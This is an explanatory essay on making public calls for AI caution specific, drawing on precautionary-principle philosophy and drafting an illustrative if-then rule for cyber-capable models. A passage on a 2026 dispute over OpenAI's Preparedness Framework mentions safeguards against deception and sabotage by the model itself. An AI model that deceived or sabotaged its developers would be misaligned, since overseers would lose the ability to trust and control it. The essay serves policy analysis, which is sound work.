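# Turning general calls for caution about AI into specific commitments

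## What do calls for caution about AI ask for?

Calls for caution about artificial intelligence (AI) are public appeals to slow, restrict or stop some part of AI development because of harms that may be very large but that nobody can yet prove. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have signed several since 2023. These appeals follow the reasoning of the precautionary principle, which lawyers and philosophers have debated since the 1980s. The term covers any principle that calls for action against a serious possible harm before science has established the harm. How far an appeal can guide a decision depends on its wording, which varies a good deal.

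### Three public appeals

The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. It has 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and GPT-4 was then the newest model from the American developer OpenAI. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

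Under the Future of Life Institute's open letter, a laboratory about to begin a very large training run in April 2023 should wait. But it is unclear exactly which runs the letter covers, because there is no agreed unit for "more powerful". The institute responded to that complaint nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not name. The end of the pause is also unclear. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but the letter did not specify whether training could resume if the protocols were unfinished. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes, there was no pause, so the question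 never came up in practice.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months after the letter, is a single sentence. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced the statement on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei wrote about the pace of AI development in essays in 2026.

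That list shows how little people commit to by signing the sentence. The heads of three companies building the largest models could sign it and carry on building them without inconsistency. A finance ministry might infer that AI safety deserves funding as a priority alongside pandemic preparedness, but not how much. But the centre never offered the sentence as a policy. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and create common knowledge, meaning that people who worried about extinction would learn how many others worried too, and would know that the others knew it.

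The third appeal falls somewhere between these two. The Future of Life Institute, which was also behind the pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its more than 134,000 signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

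The first difficulty is that superintelligence is defined inconsistently. In the statement's preamble, it means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the institute's press release, refers only to "most cognitive tasks". A system that surpassed everyone at science, law and programming but not at politics or persuasion might be prohibited under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

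Signatories disagree about what the statement asks for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings. The prohibition can be lifted if there is enough scientific agreement and public support, but it is a ban until then, and the drafters didn't name anyone to decide how much of either is enough.

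*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (pen name thezvi), who signed the statement, collects arguments about whether its vagueness matters. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had called the statement counterproductive. He could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" condition, and he thought any detailed version would be much less attractive to sign. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that they care and make plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

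Tegmark's comparison seems right about the order of events, because a demand can be reasonable before it is precise. But factory inspectors could not enforce limits on child labor until legislators had specified an age and the kinds of work covered. The statement on superintelligence is not yet that specific.

### Models, capabilities and safeguards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A computer uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a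 frontier model when the pause letter appeared but stopped being one long ago. A limit set at "more powerful than GPT-4", however, stays the same as newer models appear.

A capability is something that a model can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the larger document for policymakers, gives the example of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. The same skill can help a company find holes in its own network or help a thief break into it. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, or security that keeps thieves from copying the weights. The summary includes a warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, which is the simplest version of the worry behind all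 three appeals.

### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the closest thing to a general theory of what the signatories want, though none of the three texts contains the phrase. Some authors invoke it explicitly. Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, use it to argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

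The appeal of precaution comes largely from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators discounted the danger to the lungs because nobody had proved a causal link, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Small island states made the same point in the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador told the meeting that they could not wait for conclusive evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

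Two wordings of the precautionary principle have become standard. Governments adopted the older one as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ..." against environmental degradation. The newer one comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, and appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It states that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established every causal link, and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

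The two are easy to confuse, but they have different requirements. Under Rio, a government violates the principle if it declines to act because it lacks proof, but not if it declines because the measure costs too much or the damage would be minor and temporary. States also need to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers have not settled whether Rio obliges states to act or merely permits them to act early, though they side with those who find an obligation.

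Wingspread goes further by calling for measures to be taken, with no minimum for how serious the harm must be and no limit on what the measures may cost. It doesn't specify the measures. It also leaves some room for judgement, because those who apply the principle must do so openly and democratically, and must examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

Reversing the burden of proof means that proponents of an activity must show to some standard that it is safe before they begin. Under ordinary regulation, opponents must show to some standard that it is harmful before anyone bans it. This is the part of the principle that readers most often misunderstand. Critics have taken it to mean that an inventor must prove an invention absolutely safe, which nobody could do even for a bicycle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misconception, although the Wingspread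 organisers' summary of the principle lends it some support by having those responsible for an activity "vouch for its harmlessness". The reversal also gives companies a reason to run safety tests, whereas a company that may proceed until somebody else demonstrates harm may prefer not to look for evidence of it.

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and its tests cannot establish whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If Rio applied to AI as well as the environment, the developer could not put off a cost-effective filter because the danger is unproven, but it could still argue that the filter is not cost-effective. Under Wingspread, the developer should take some measure and is responsible for producing evidence that the model is safe. Neither text specifies whether the measure should be a filter, a delay or the end of the project, or how good the evidence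 has to be.

On this last point, the pause letter is more definite than either wording. Its signatories wanted the new protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. This reverses the burden of proof, as Wingspread does, and sets a very demanding threshold. The 2025 statement also puts the burden on those who want to build, while the May 2023 statement doesn't assign it to anyone.

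### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Both wordings refer to a lack of scientific certainty, which can take more than one form. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when the results of a choice are not known in advance, distinguish three situations. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person faces risk when she knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as at a roulette table. She faces uncertainty when she knows the possible outcomes but has only partial or imprecise probabilities for them, or none. She faces ignorance when she does not know all the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that some authors also use "ignorance" when there is no information about probabilities, even if all the possible outcomes are known.

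Cases of pure risk, where the probabilities are known, are rare. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found clear examples only in textbooks, among dice and coins assumed to be fair. When an expert states an exact probability for some accident, we must still allow for the chance that the expert is wrong. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also described how the stakes change what people are willing to treat as settled. A man who opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty would say he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks permission to pull the trigger, he can refuse without being irrational. Every precautionary principle relies on something like this idea that evidence good enough for an ordinary purpose may not be good enough when one or more lives are at stake.

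Frontier AI involves both uncertainty about how likely known outcomes are and ignorance of what else could happen. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) separates doubt about what the effects will be, and whom they will touch, from doubt about how likely they are. For example, a cyberattack carried out with a model's help is easy to describe, but nobody can estimate its probability. There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's phrase "radical uncertainty" for these, and treats it as a further obstacle that would remain even if all the missing probabilities were known. Researchers disagree about whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all. The percentages people attach to that threat are degrees of belief and, unlike an insurer's figure for house fires, are not based on a record of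 past cases.

The usual way to weigh a safety measure is to multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the cost of the measure. Without probabilities, this total cannot be calculated, so neither advocates nor opponents of a pause can appeal to it. Policymakers must still choose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their position as an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

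### Specific commitments and adequate ones

Critics of precaution make two main objections. One is that a call for caution is empty, because almost anyone can accept it without doing anything differently. The other, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous, is that a call strong enough to change what people do rules out every option, because both regulating and not regulating could cause harm.

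Whether or not these objections are right, a reply to them has to distinguish between a commitment being specific and being adequate. A commitment is specific if an outsider who knows the facts can tell what it requires at the moment of decision. It is adequate if doing what it requires would reduce the danger enough. For example, a promise to ask every new model ten questions about explosives before release is specific but nearly worthless. If a developer instead promises to do whatever is necessary for safety, the commitment is adequate by definition, but nobody can tell what it requires. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. Such commitments are meant to be specific, but they can still be inadequate.

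The pause letter shows that a request can be specific without being sufficient for its purpose. Its request for a six-month pause would have been about as specific as such requests get if it had included a number for the computing threshold. Yet the Future of Life Institute conceded in its answers to critics that the work it wanted done, which involved coordination among many parties, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would help build the political will for the rest. A laboratory could have complied fully and resumed training in the autumn of 2023 with most of that work still to be done.

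## Are calls for caution too vague to guide a decision?

Unlike the pause letter, the precautionary principle specifies neither an action nor a period, and critics have complained about its vagueness for more than thirty years. Daniel Bodansky, a legal scholar, wrote in 1991 that it was "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard". According to Ahteensuu's *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms* (2007), his reason was that the principle does not specify how much caution to take. An official who uses it to set a pesticide limit may act before the science is complete, but she still has to decide without its guidance whether to ban the product, halve the permitted dose or require a warning label.

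Bodansky still thought that the principle could serve as a general goal if officials used discretion in applying it. Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan, who study environmental policy, wrote in 1999 that it is "vague enough to be acknowledged by all governments", however well or badly those governments protect the environment. They meant this partly as praise, because they thought the principle would stay "politically potent" only while it remained "tantalizingly ill-defined". Its meaning in any one case would emerge when the interested parties traded off costs against benefits. The one-sentence statement on extinction from AI attracted signatures for much the same reason, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a particular model.

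### Are the weak versions trivial?

Some critics say the milder wordings are worse than vague because nobody disagrees with them. Sunstein complains that they mean only that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. In an article for the Cato Institute, he called the weak versions "sensible" and declined to discuss them. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon was similarly critical. She read a weak version as permission to take precautions, so anyone could comply with it without taking any.

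Sunstein's premise is doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many historical cases in which people argued against regulation, despite some evidence of harm, because nobody had proved the link beyond dispute. People who argue this way are rejecting the weak principle in practice, whether or not they would endorse it in theory.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds more in the weak version than Sunstein does. He treats it as a constraint on decision rules that excludes any rule leading to paralysis when the science is uncertain. An official who insists on cost-benefit analysis when there are no probabilities to put into it will wait indefinitely, so under Steel's principle she should use another method. But the principle does not determine which policy to adopt. In Steel's own example, a government deciding whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts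 per billion of arsenic in drinking water cannot use it to pick a number. The weak versions are therefore not trivial, but Bodansky's complaint still applies to them.

### Turner and Hartzell's repairs

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, tried to make the principle more precise, starting with the Wingspread wording and repairing one fault after another. They concluded that this approach cannot work, because the principle becomes less plausible each time it becomes more precise.

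Wingspread calls for precautionary measures without naming who must take them or pay for them. Turner and Hartzell therefore assigned the duty to whoever does the risky activity or contributes to it. But contributors might include a shopper who buys genetically modified food, even if it has no label, and a government that fails to regulate it.

The phrase "human health or the environment" caused more trouble because the two goals can conflict. Genetically modified crops, for example, might feed hungry people but damage ecosystems. Turner and Hartzell split the principle into one for health and one for the environment, but anyone who accepts both still faces the conflict unless she ranks them.

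They then asked what counts as a threat of harm. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat. People's hunches about harm have also often been wrong. For many years, for example, people believed that forest fires always damaged the environment. If the principle requires some preliminary evidence, somebody must say how much, and requiring more evidence excludes more of the uncertain cases that people wanted the principle to cover.

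A "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage while the activity continues, or arranging in advance to repair the damage afterwards. Turner and Hartzell's next version required people to take whichever measures they judge most effective, which rules out gestures meant for onlookers. But to know which measures are most effective, people have to understand how the activity causes the harm, and they do not. The revision also leaves the judgement to the people who profit from the activity, a weakness that Turner and Hartzell do not mention.

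None of these versions set an upper limit on precautions, since one can nearly always imagine another measure. Their last revision called for the most cost-effective measures available. That prevents excess, but it brings back the cost-benefit analysis that the principle was supposed to replace. Turner and Hartzell suspected that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They accepted that it might work well as a "banner" for people who share a concern for the environment, but thought its vagueness could only be a weakness in a rule for decisions.

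The strongest part of this argument is the conflict between evidence and remedy. The less people know about a danger, the less they know about what would reduce it, and rewording the principle doesn't change that. The general conclusion is less secure, because Turner and Hartzell required each revision to cover, in a single sentence, everything from weedkiller in a kitchen garden to transgenic salmon. They showed that a universal principle is hard to make precise, but they did not try a rule for one kind of activity.

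### Four blanks to fill

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, conceded that the principle lacks a clear definition and that this is a problem. They considered the defence that other decision rules are just as vague, such as a rule to make only scientifically justified reductions in risk. They found this defence weak because the faults of other rules do not improve the precautionary principle, and because older rules have years of official guidance and court cases that partly make up for loose wording.

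Ahteensuu relied more heavily on that defence. The principle of sustainable development also has several competing definitions, and legal principles in general, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described them, give a reason for deciding one way without settling the decision. Critics therefore have to show that precaution is vague in a different and worse way than other principles. This defence may be enough to justify keeping the principle in law, but it doesn't help the official decide what to do about the pesticide.

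Sandin and colleagues first separated argumentative versions of the precautionary principle from prescriptive ones to make it usable. An argumentative version limits the reasons people may give in a debate. Rio's Principle 15 is an example. Turner and Hartzell noticed that a company can comply with it while taking no precautions, as long as the company does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. A prescriptive version, such as the Wingspread statement, requires somebody to act.

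Sandin and colleagues argue that most prescriptive versions of the precautionary principle share a form: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. To apply this form, drafters must specify its four parts by stating which harms the rule covers, what level of evidence short of full certainty is enough, which measures follow, and whether those measures are compulsory or only allowed.

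The philosopher Neil Manson proposed a similar structure with a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, which correspond to harm, evidence and response. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, abbreviate it to "if D and E, then R", where E stands for the epistemological condition, their name for the knowledge condition. Manson's scheme leaves out force, and McKinnon's objection shows why that matters. "The developer may delay release" and "the developer must delay release" have the same damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy, but a developer can ignore the first. Steel deliberately leaves force out of his version too, because he treats what the principle recommends as a separate question from how far anyone is bound to follow it. That works in a theory of the principle, but readers of a company's written policy need to know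 whether a measure is a duty or an option.

Anyone drafting a rule about caution has to specify separately how strong the evidence of a risk must be and how probable the harm must be. Carter and Peterson imagine somebody who knows for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, but has only weak grounds for believing that another has an 80% chance of doing so. A rule that requires "strong evidence of a serious risk" is not enough to determine which activity to restrict first.

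Sandin and colleagues accepted phrases such as "strong scientific evidence", perhaps combined with a de minimis level, a probability below which a possible harm may be ignored. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985 required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Sandin and colleagues rightly pointed out that courts regularly interpret wording this loose, but that means the wording is usable because there is a court to decide what it requires.

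### Judge, timing and exit

Suppose a developer's policy requires it to restrict access to a model if there is good evidence that the model could help criminals break into computers. The policy specifies a harm, a level of evidence and a required response, but it would still fail in at least three places.

It does not say who decides whether the evidence is good. A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows the problem. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and Altman called it the company's first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the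 model itself. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called its own wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

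The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the wording, because OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts. The framework named nobody outside the company to settle either disagreement before the release. An outside judge would have given a single answer by then, though it might have been wrong. California's attorney general can seek fines when a developer breaks its own published framework, so the dispute could still be judged afterward.

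Carter and Peterson give a further reason to specify who will judge. Many people think that a graver harm justifies action on weaker evidence. If so, whoever rates the harm also sets the standard of evidence, and different parties will rate it differently. An environmental regulator would consider the loss of an Alaskan salmon species severe, while a construction company that wants to build there would not. A developer that judges its own models has a similar interest in rating the harm as less severe.

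The policy also has no dates. A developer could find good evidence in March, restrict access in November and truthfully say it had kept its promise. It could also put off testing until after the release, and so have no evidence to act on. Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, lists timing among the four elements of any precautionary principle, along with the trigger, the response and what he calls iteration. He is mainly concerned with whether regulators may act before the uncertainty is resolved, but a developer needs deadlines for gathering evidence and acting on it.

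Finally, the policy includes no conditions for lifting the restriction. Without them, a restriction either lasts forever or ends when it becomes inconvenient. Applegate addresses this problem through iteration. He argues that because regulators act on incomplete knowledge, their action is provisional, and somebody should then reduce the uncertainty. Versions of the principle differ over who must produce the new information, when, and how persuasive it has to be.

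The four blanks, plus judge, timing and exit, make seven specification questions. A precautionary rule that answers all seven has a trigger (an observable condition that brings it into effect), and the people bound by the rule can know what to do when that condition is met.

### From "be careful" to a rule

Everyone can agree with the advice "be careful with models that can break into computers", but it leaves all seven questions unanswered. Such models are a current concern, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classes one of the company's models, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. The rule below is invented, and a different drafter could reasonably choose other numbers.

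| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone uses the model to take control of an organisation's computer network without permission. |
| Evidence | An outside testing firm removes the model's filters and gives it 48 hours, without human help, on each of 20 copies of well-defended company networks. The model controls a network if it opens a hidden file that only the administrator can read. Three or more successes meet the condition. So does a test that the firm cannot complete. |
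| Response | The developer sells access only to customers who defend networks for a living and whose identity it has checked. An automated monitor ends any session in which the model attacks a network that the customer has not registered. |
| Force | The developer must take both measures, and its board cannot waive them. |
| Judge | The testing firm decides whether the model has met the condition. A panel of three, which the firm and the developer appoint in advance, settles disputes about wording within ten days. The measures apply in the meantime. |
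| Timing | The firm tests before any customer has access and again after each further round of training. The developer puts the measures in place before sales begin, or within 72 hours if a model already on sale meets the condition. |
| Exit | Once every three months the developer may request a retest with the model's filters on. If the model controls no more than one network in each of two fresh sets of 20, the measures end, but the filters must stay. |

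The harm had to be defined more narrowly than "breaking into computers", which covers both a security team testing its employer's network and a teenager guessing a sister's password. Security teams use frontier models for useful work, and guessing a password doesn't require one. The narrower wording also leaves out fraudulent emails, so anyone who worries about those will need another rule.

The rule's evidence standard had to specify what to measure. The probability of an attack is unknown, but a testing firm can find out whether the model is able to take over a copy of a hospital's network. The rule therefore has a capability threshold, a trigger defined by what the model can do, and it takes effect while the harm is still unproven. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating the model as High in cybersecurity while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached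 that threshold. The rule in the table is stricter about what counts as evidence. A frightening anecdote does not trigger it, but a test that the firm could not finish does, so a developer gains nothing by obstructing the test.

The response uses two of the four kinds of measure that Turner and Hartzell distinguished. Checking customers makes a break-in less likely, and the monitor limits the damage if one begins. Both have precedents, since OpenAI listed "trusted access" and "automated monitoring" among its measures for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The developer does not have to abandon the model or compensate victims. Whether that is too little or too much depends on proportionality, the requirement that a response match the threat and the costs. A drafter can change the measures without changing the other six answers.

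### Would two people act alike?

Suppose two managers at rival companies are each responsible for releasing a model, and each receives a report that her company's model took control of four out of twenty networks. One believes that such models help defenders more than attackers, while the other expects a wave of attacks on hospitals. If they are only told to be careful, the first publishes a warning and starts selling the model, the second cancels the product, and both can say they were careful. Under the rule, both check their customers and switch on the monitor, whatever they believe about the risk of attacks.

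The two managers would still disagree about some cases. A volunteer who maintains a free program that many hospitals use might apply for access. She defends networks, but not as her job, so one manager would admit her and the other would refuse. The panel would have to decide, and its decision would guide both companies in the next such case, as court decisions have done for the older rules that Sandin and colleagues had in mind. The managers might also disagree if the model controlled only two networks. The rule then requires nothing, but the worried manager may restrict access anyway.

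A more serious gap appears if the managers get their evidence from separate tests. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of taking control of each network, independently of the others. The chance of at least three successes in twenty attempts is then 1 − [0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ + 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸], or about 32%, so two firms testing this model would reach opposite verdicts about 44% of the time. The problem is much smaller for models further from the threshold. A model with a 2% success rate would meet the condition less than 1% of the time, and a model with a 30% rate would meet it about 96% of the time. A larger test would also reduce the problem. With 200 networks and a threshold of 30, the model with the 10% rate would meet the condition only about 2% of the time, though the test would cost roughly ten times as much.

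So two people with the same evidence would nearly always act alike, which is what the test required. Whether they would have the same evidence about a given model depends on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

### Does precision still cost plausibility?

Turner and Hartzell would expect a rule this precise to face decisive objections, and it does face objections. A model that controls two networks is hardly safer than one that controls three. The rule's exit condition is also too easy to meet. A filtered model that still takes over one network in ten has about a 15% chance of passing each retest by luck, and about a 49% chance of passing at least once if it makes four attempts in a year. This defect makes it a bad idea to adopt the rule as it stands.

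But the defect is visible only because the exit has numbers in it, and a drafter can repair it by asking for more networks or fewer retests, without making the rule less precise. Turner and Hartzell could not repair their principle this way, because any wording that suited salmon also had to suit weedkiller. A narrow rule covers less, however. The rule on break-ins does not apply to biological weapons, or to dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

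Hartzell later moved towards narrow rules. Writing as Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, she argued in *From 'the' Precautionary Principle to Precautionary Principles* (2013) that people should stop looking for a single principle and defend several, each of limited scope. Steel objected that this position is unstable, because either the separate principles have something substantial in common, in which case there is a unified principle, or "precaution" is an empty label. This objection does little to weaken the case for narrow rules, since rules on break-ins and on arsenic can share a reason for acting before there is proof and still need different triggers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several authors who make much the same distinction between a principle, which expresses an obligation, and rules, which state what follows from it in particular circumstances.

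*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) is one serious later attempt to keep a single general formulation and make it usable. It sets out five premises about a technology. Roughly, the technology has to bring some benefit, and there has to be a scientifically plausible link between it and a significant harm that the potential victims would not agree to risk and that the benefit would not outweigh. If all five premises hold, society must use a safer alternative where there is a practicable one. If there isn't, it must adopt satisfactory safeguards before using the technology, and if no such safeguards exist, it must ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering it. Each community is to settle its own version of the principle by public debate.

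Unlike Wingspread, this scheme at least partly answers all seven questions, and it is hard to call implausible. But its verdicts depend mostly on how people interpret "significant", "practicable" and "satisfactory". When Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar applied the scheme to limits on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic, they found some restrictions clearly justified and thought a case could be made against others. Two ministers with the same evidence could apply it and disagree about which borders to close. So Turner and Hartzell still seem right about general formulations.

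Their point about evidence and remedy also applies even to the narrow rule. The two managers do not have to work out which measure is most effective, because the drafter chose one. But the drafter knew no more than they do about how criminals would use the model, and may have chosen badly. A thief with a stolen identity could pass the customer check, so the rule may be specific but inadequate. The restriction could also do harm. If the panel decides against the volunteer, she will have to look for security holes in her program without the model, and the hospitals that use her program may stay exposed for longer.

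## Does precaution forbid every option, including doing nothing?

The volunteer who loses access to the model illustrates a broader objection, that a precaution can cause the same kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Sunstein built the best-known argument against strong precaution on this point in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between.

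### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein's target is a version under which regulators must act against any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the action. To avoid absurdity he adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, so one crank's warning is not enough. The argument then has three steps:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
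2. Every available step carries such a risk, including regulating and doing nothing.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids every available step.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first premise is close to a definition of the strong version. Sunstein argues mostly for the second, describing three ways a regulation can be dangerous. First, it may take away a benefit. Mandatory long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Second, it may push people towards something worse, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. Third, it costs money, and several economists have argued that expensive regulations cause deaths by making people poorer. One estimate was a death for every $7.25 million spent, and another was one for every $15 million.

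Steel also used the example of arsenic in drinking water, where American officials were considering whether to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives a year. If every $7.25 million spent causes one death, spending $200 million would cause about 28 deaths; at $15 million per death, it would cause about 13. Applied literally, the strong principle rules out both limits, because keeping the old one might kill more than a hundred people a year and adopting the new one might kill 28.

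Sunstein does not vouch for the figures on deaths per dollar, and he notes that other economists doubt them. He doesn't need to, because the strong principle treats a disputed but plausible link as enough to require precaution. Anyone who accepts speculative evidence that arsenic is harmful must also accept speculative evidence that the expense of removing it is harmful. The argument therefore works against the strong principle, but it might not work against a version that requires better evidence.

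One could resist the second premise by denying that inaction counts as a step. An official who delays a drug, for example, does not poison anyone. The philosophers John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to resolve the paradox in a similar way, by distinguishing kinds of duty, such as a duty not to cause harm and a duty to prevent it. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, replies that the distinction does not help in many crucial cases. One of Sunstein's examples supports him. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet government relocated 400,000 people to protect them from fallout, and the relocation itself may have caused depression and suicides. If so, the government caused that harm directly, and a duty not to cause harm would count against the precaution.

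### Why people miss the problem

Even if the strong principle forbids everything, many people believe they follow it. Sunstein argues that they can believe this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, so they fear a new drug's side effects more than going without the drug. They assume that nature is benign. They judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which is why air crashes worry the public more than heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They also overlook a rule's effects elsewhere.

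Clarke adds a less psychological reason, which is that the usual wordings of the precautionary principle apply to one proposed activity at a time, whereas cost-benefit analysis compares options. When people apply the principle to a power station, nothing prompts them to apply it to a ban on the station too.

Sandin had defended precaution as common sense, using the example of a hiker who thinks of drinking from a mountain stream. There might be a dead reindeer upstream, so he doesn't drink, or he boils the water first. Clarke suspects that the hiker unconsciously keeps track of his thirst, so he is really balancing two risks. That seems plausible, since a hiker close to collapse would presumably drink.

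Sunstein's psychological account explains why the strong principle seems to give guidance, but it cannot show which risks people are neglecting in a particular dispute. He grants that some biases lead people to take too little precaution. Officials neglect distant dangers, and most people are too optimistic about their own safety, so an appeal to precaution may sometimes correct a mistake.

### The catastrophe principle

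Manson, whose three-part structure for precautionary rules appeared in the last section, reached a similar conclusion by considering a more extreme principle. This catastrophe principle requires a remedy whenever an activity could end in catastrophe, however improbable that is.

He compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because believing requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is enormous. The standard objection is that there are many possible gods. Thor might exist and admit to heaven only those who believe in him alone, so by the same reasoning people should not believe in Pascal's God.

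Manson's example, as Clarke reports it, is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Climate change could be catastrophic, so the catastrophe principle requires the United States to apply the treaty. But deep cuts might cause a global depression, which might cause chaos, and a dictatorship might then replace American democracy. That would also be a catastrophe, so the principle also requires the United States not to apply the treaty.

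Sunstein has to find a plausible danger in each remedy, while Manson only has to imagine one, which anybody can do for any policy. This also makes the catastrophe principle easier to repair, because a rule that requires some evidence of a link between the activity and the disaster will usually exclude the dictatorship.

### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson, one of the co-authors of *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, published a more formal objection in 2006. He proved that a modest precautionary rule contradicts three conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the theorem and then attacks it. Peterson uses "fatal" for any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. In plain words, the four conditions are:

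- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- Order: for any two acts there is a definite preference, which never runs both ways and never goes round in a circle.
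- Trade-off: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but non-fatal one more likely, some non-negligible drop in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

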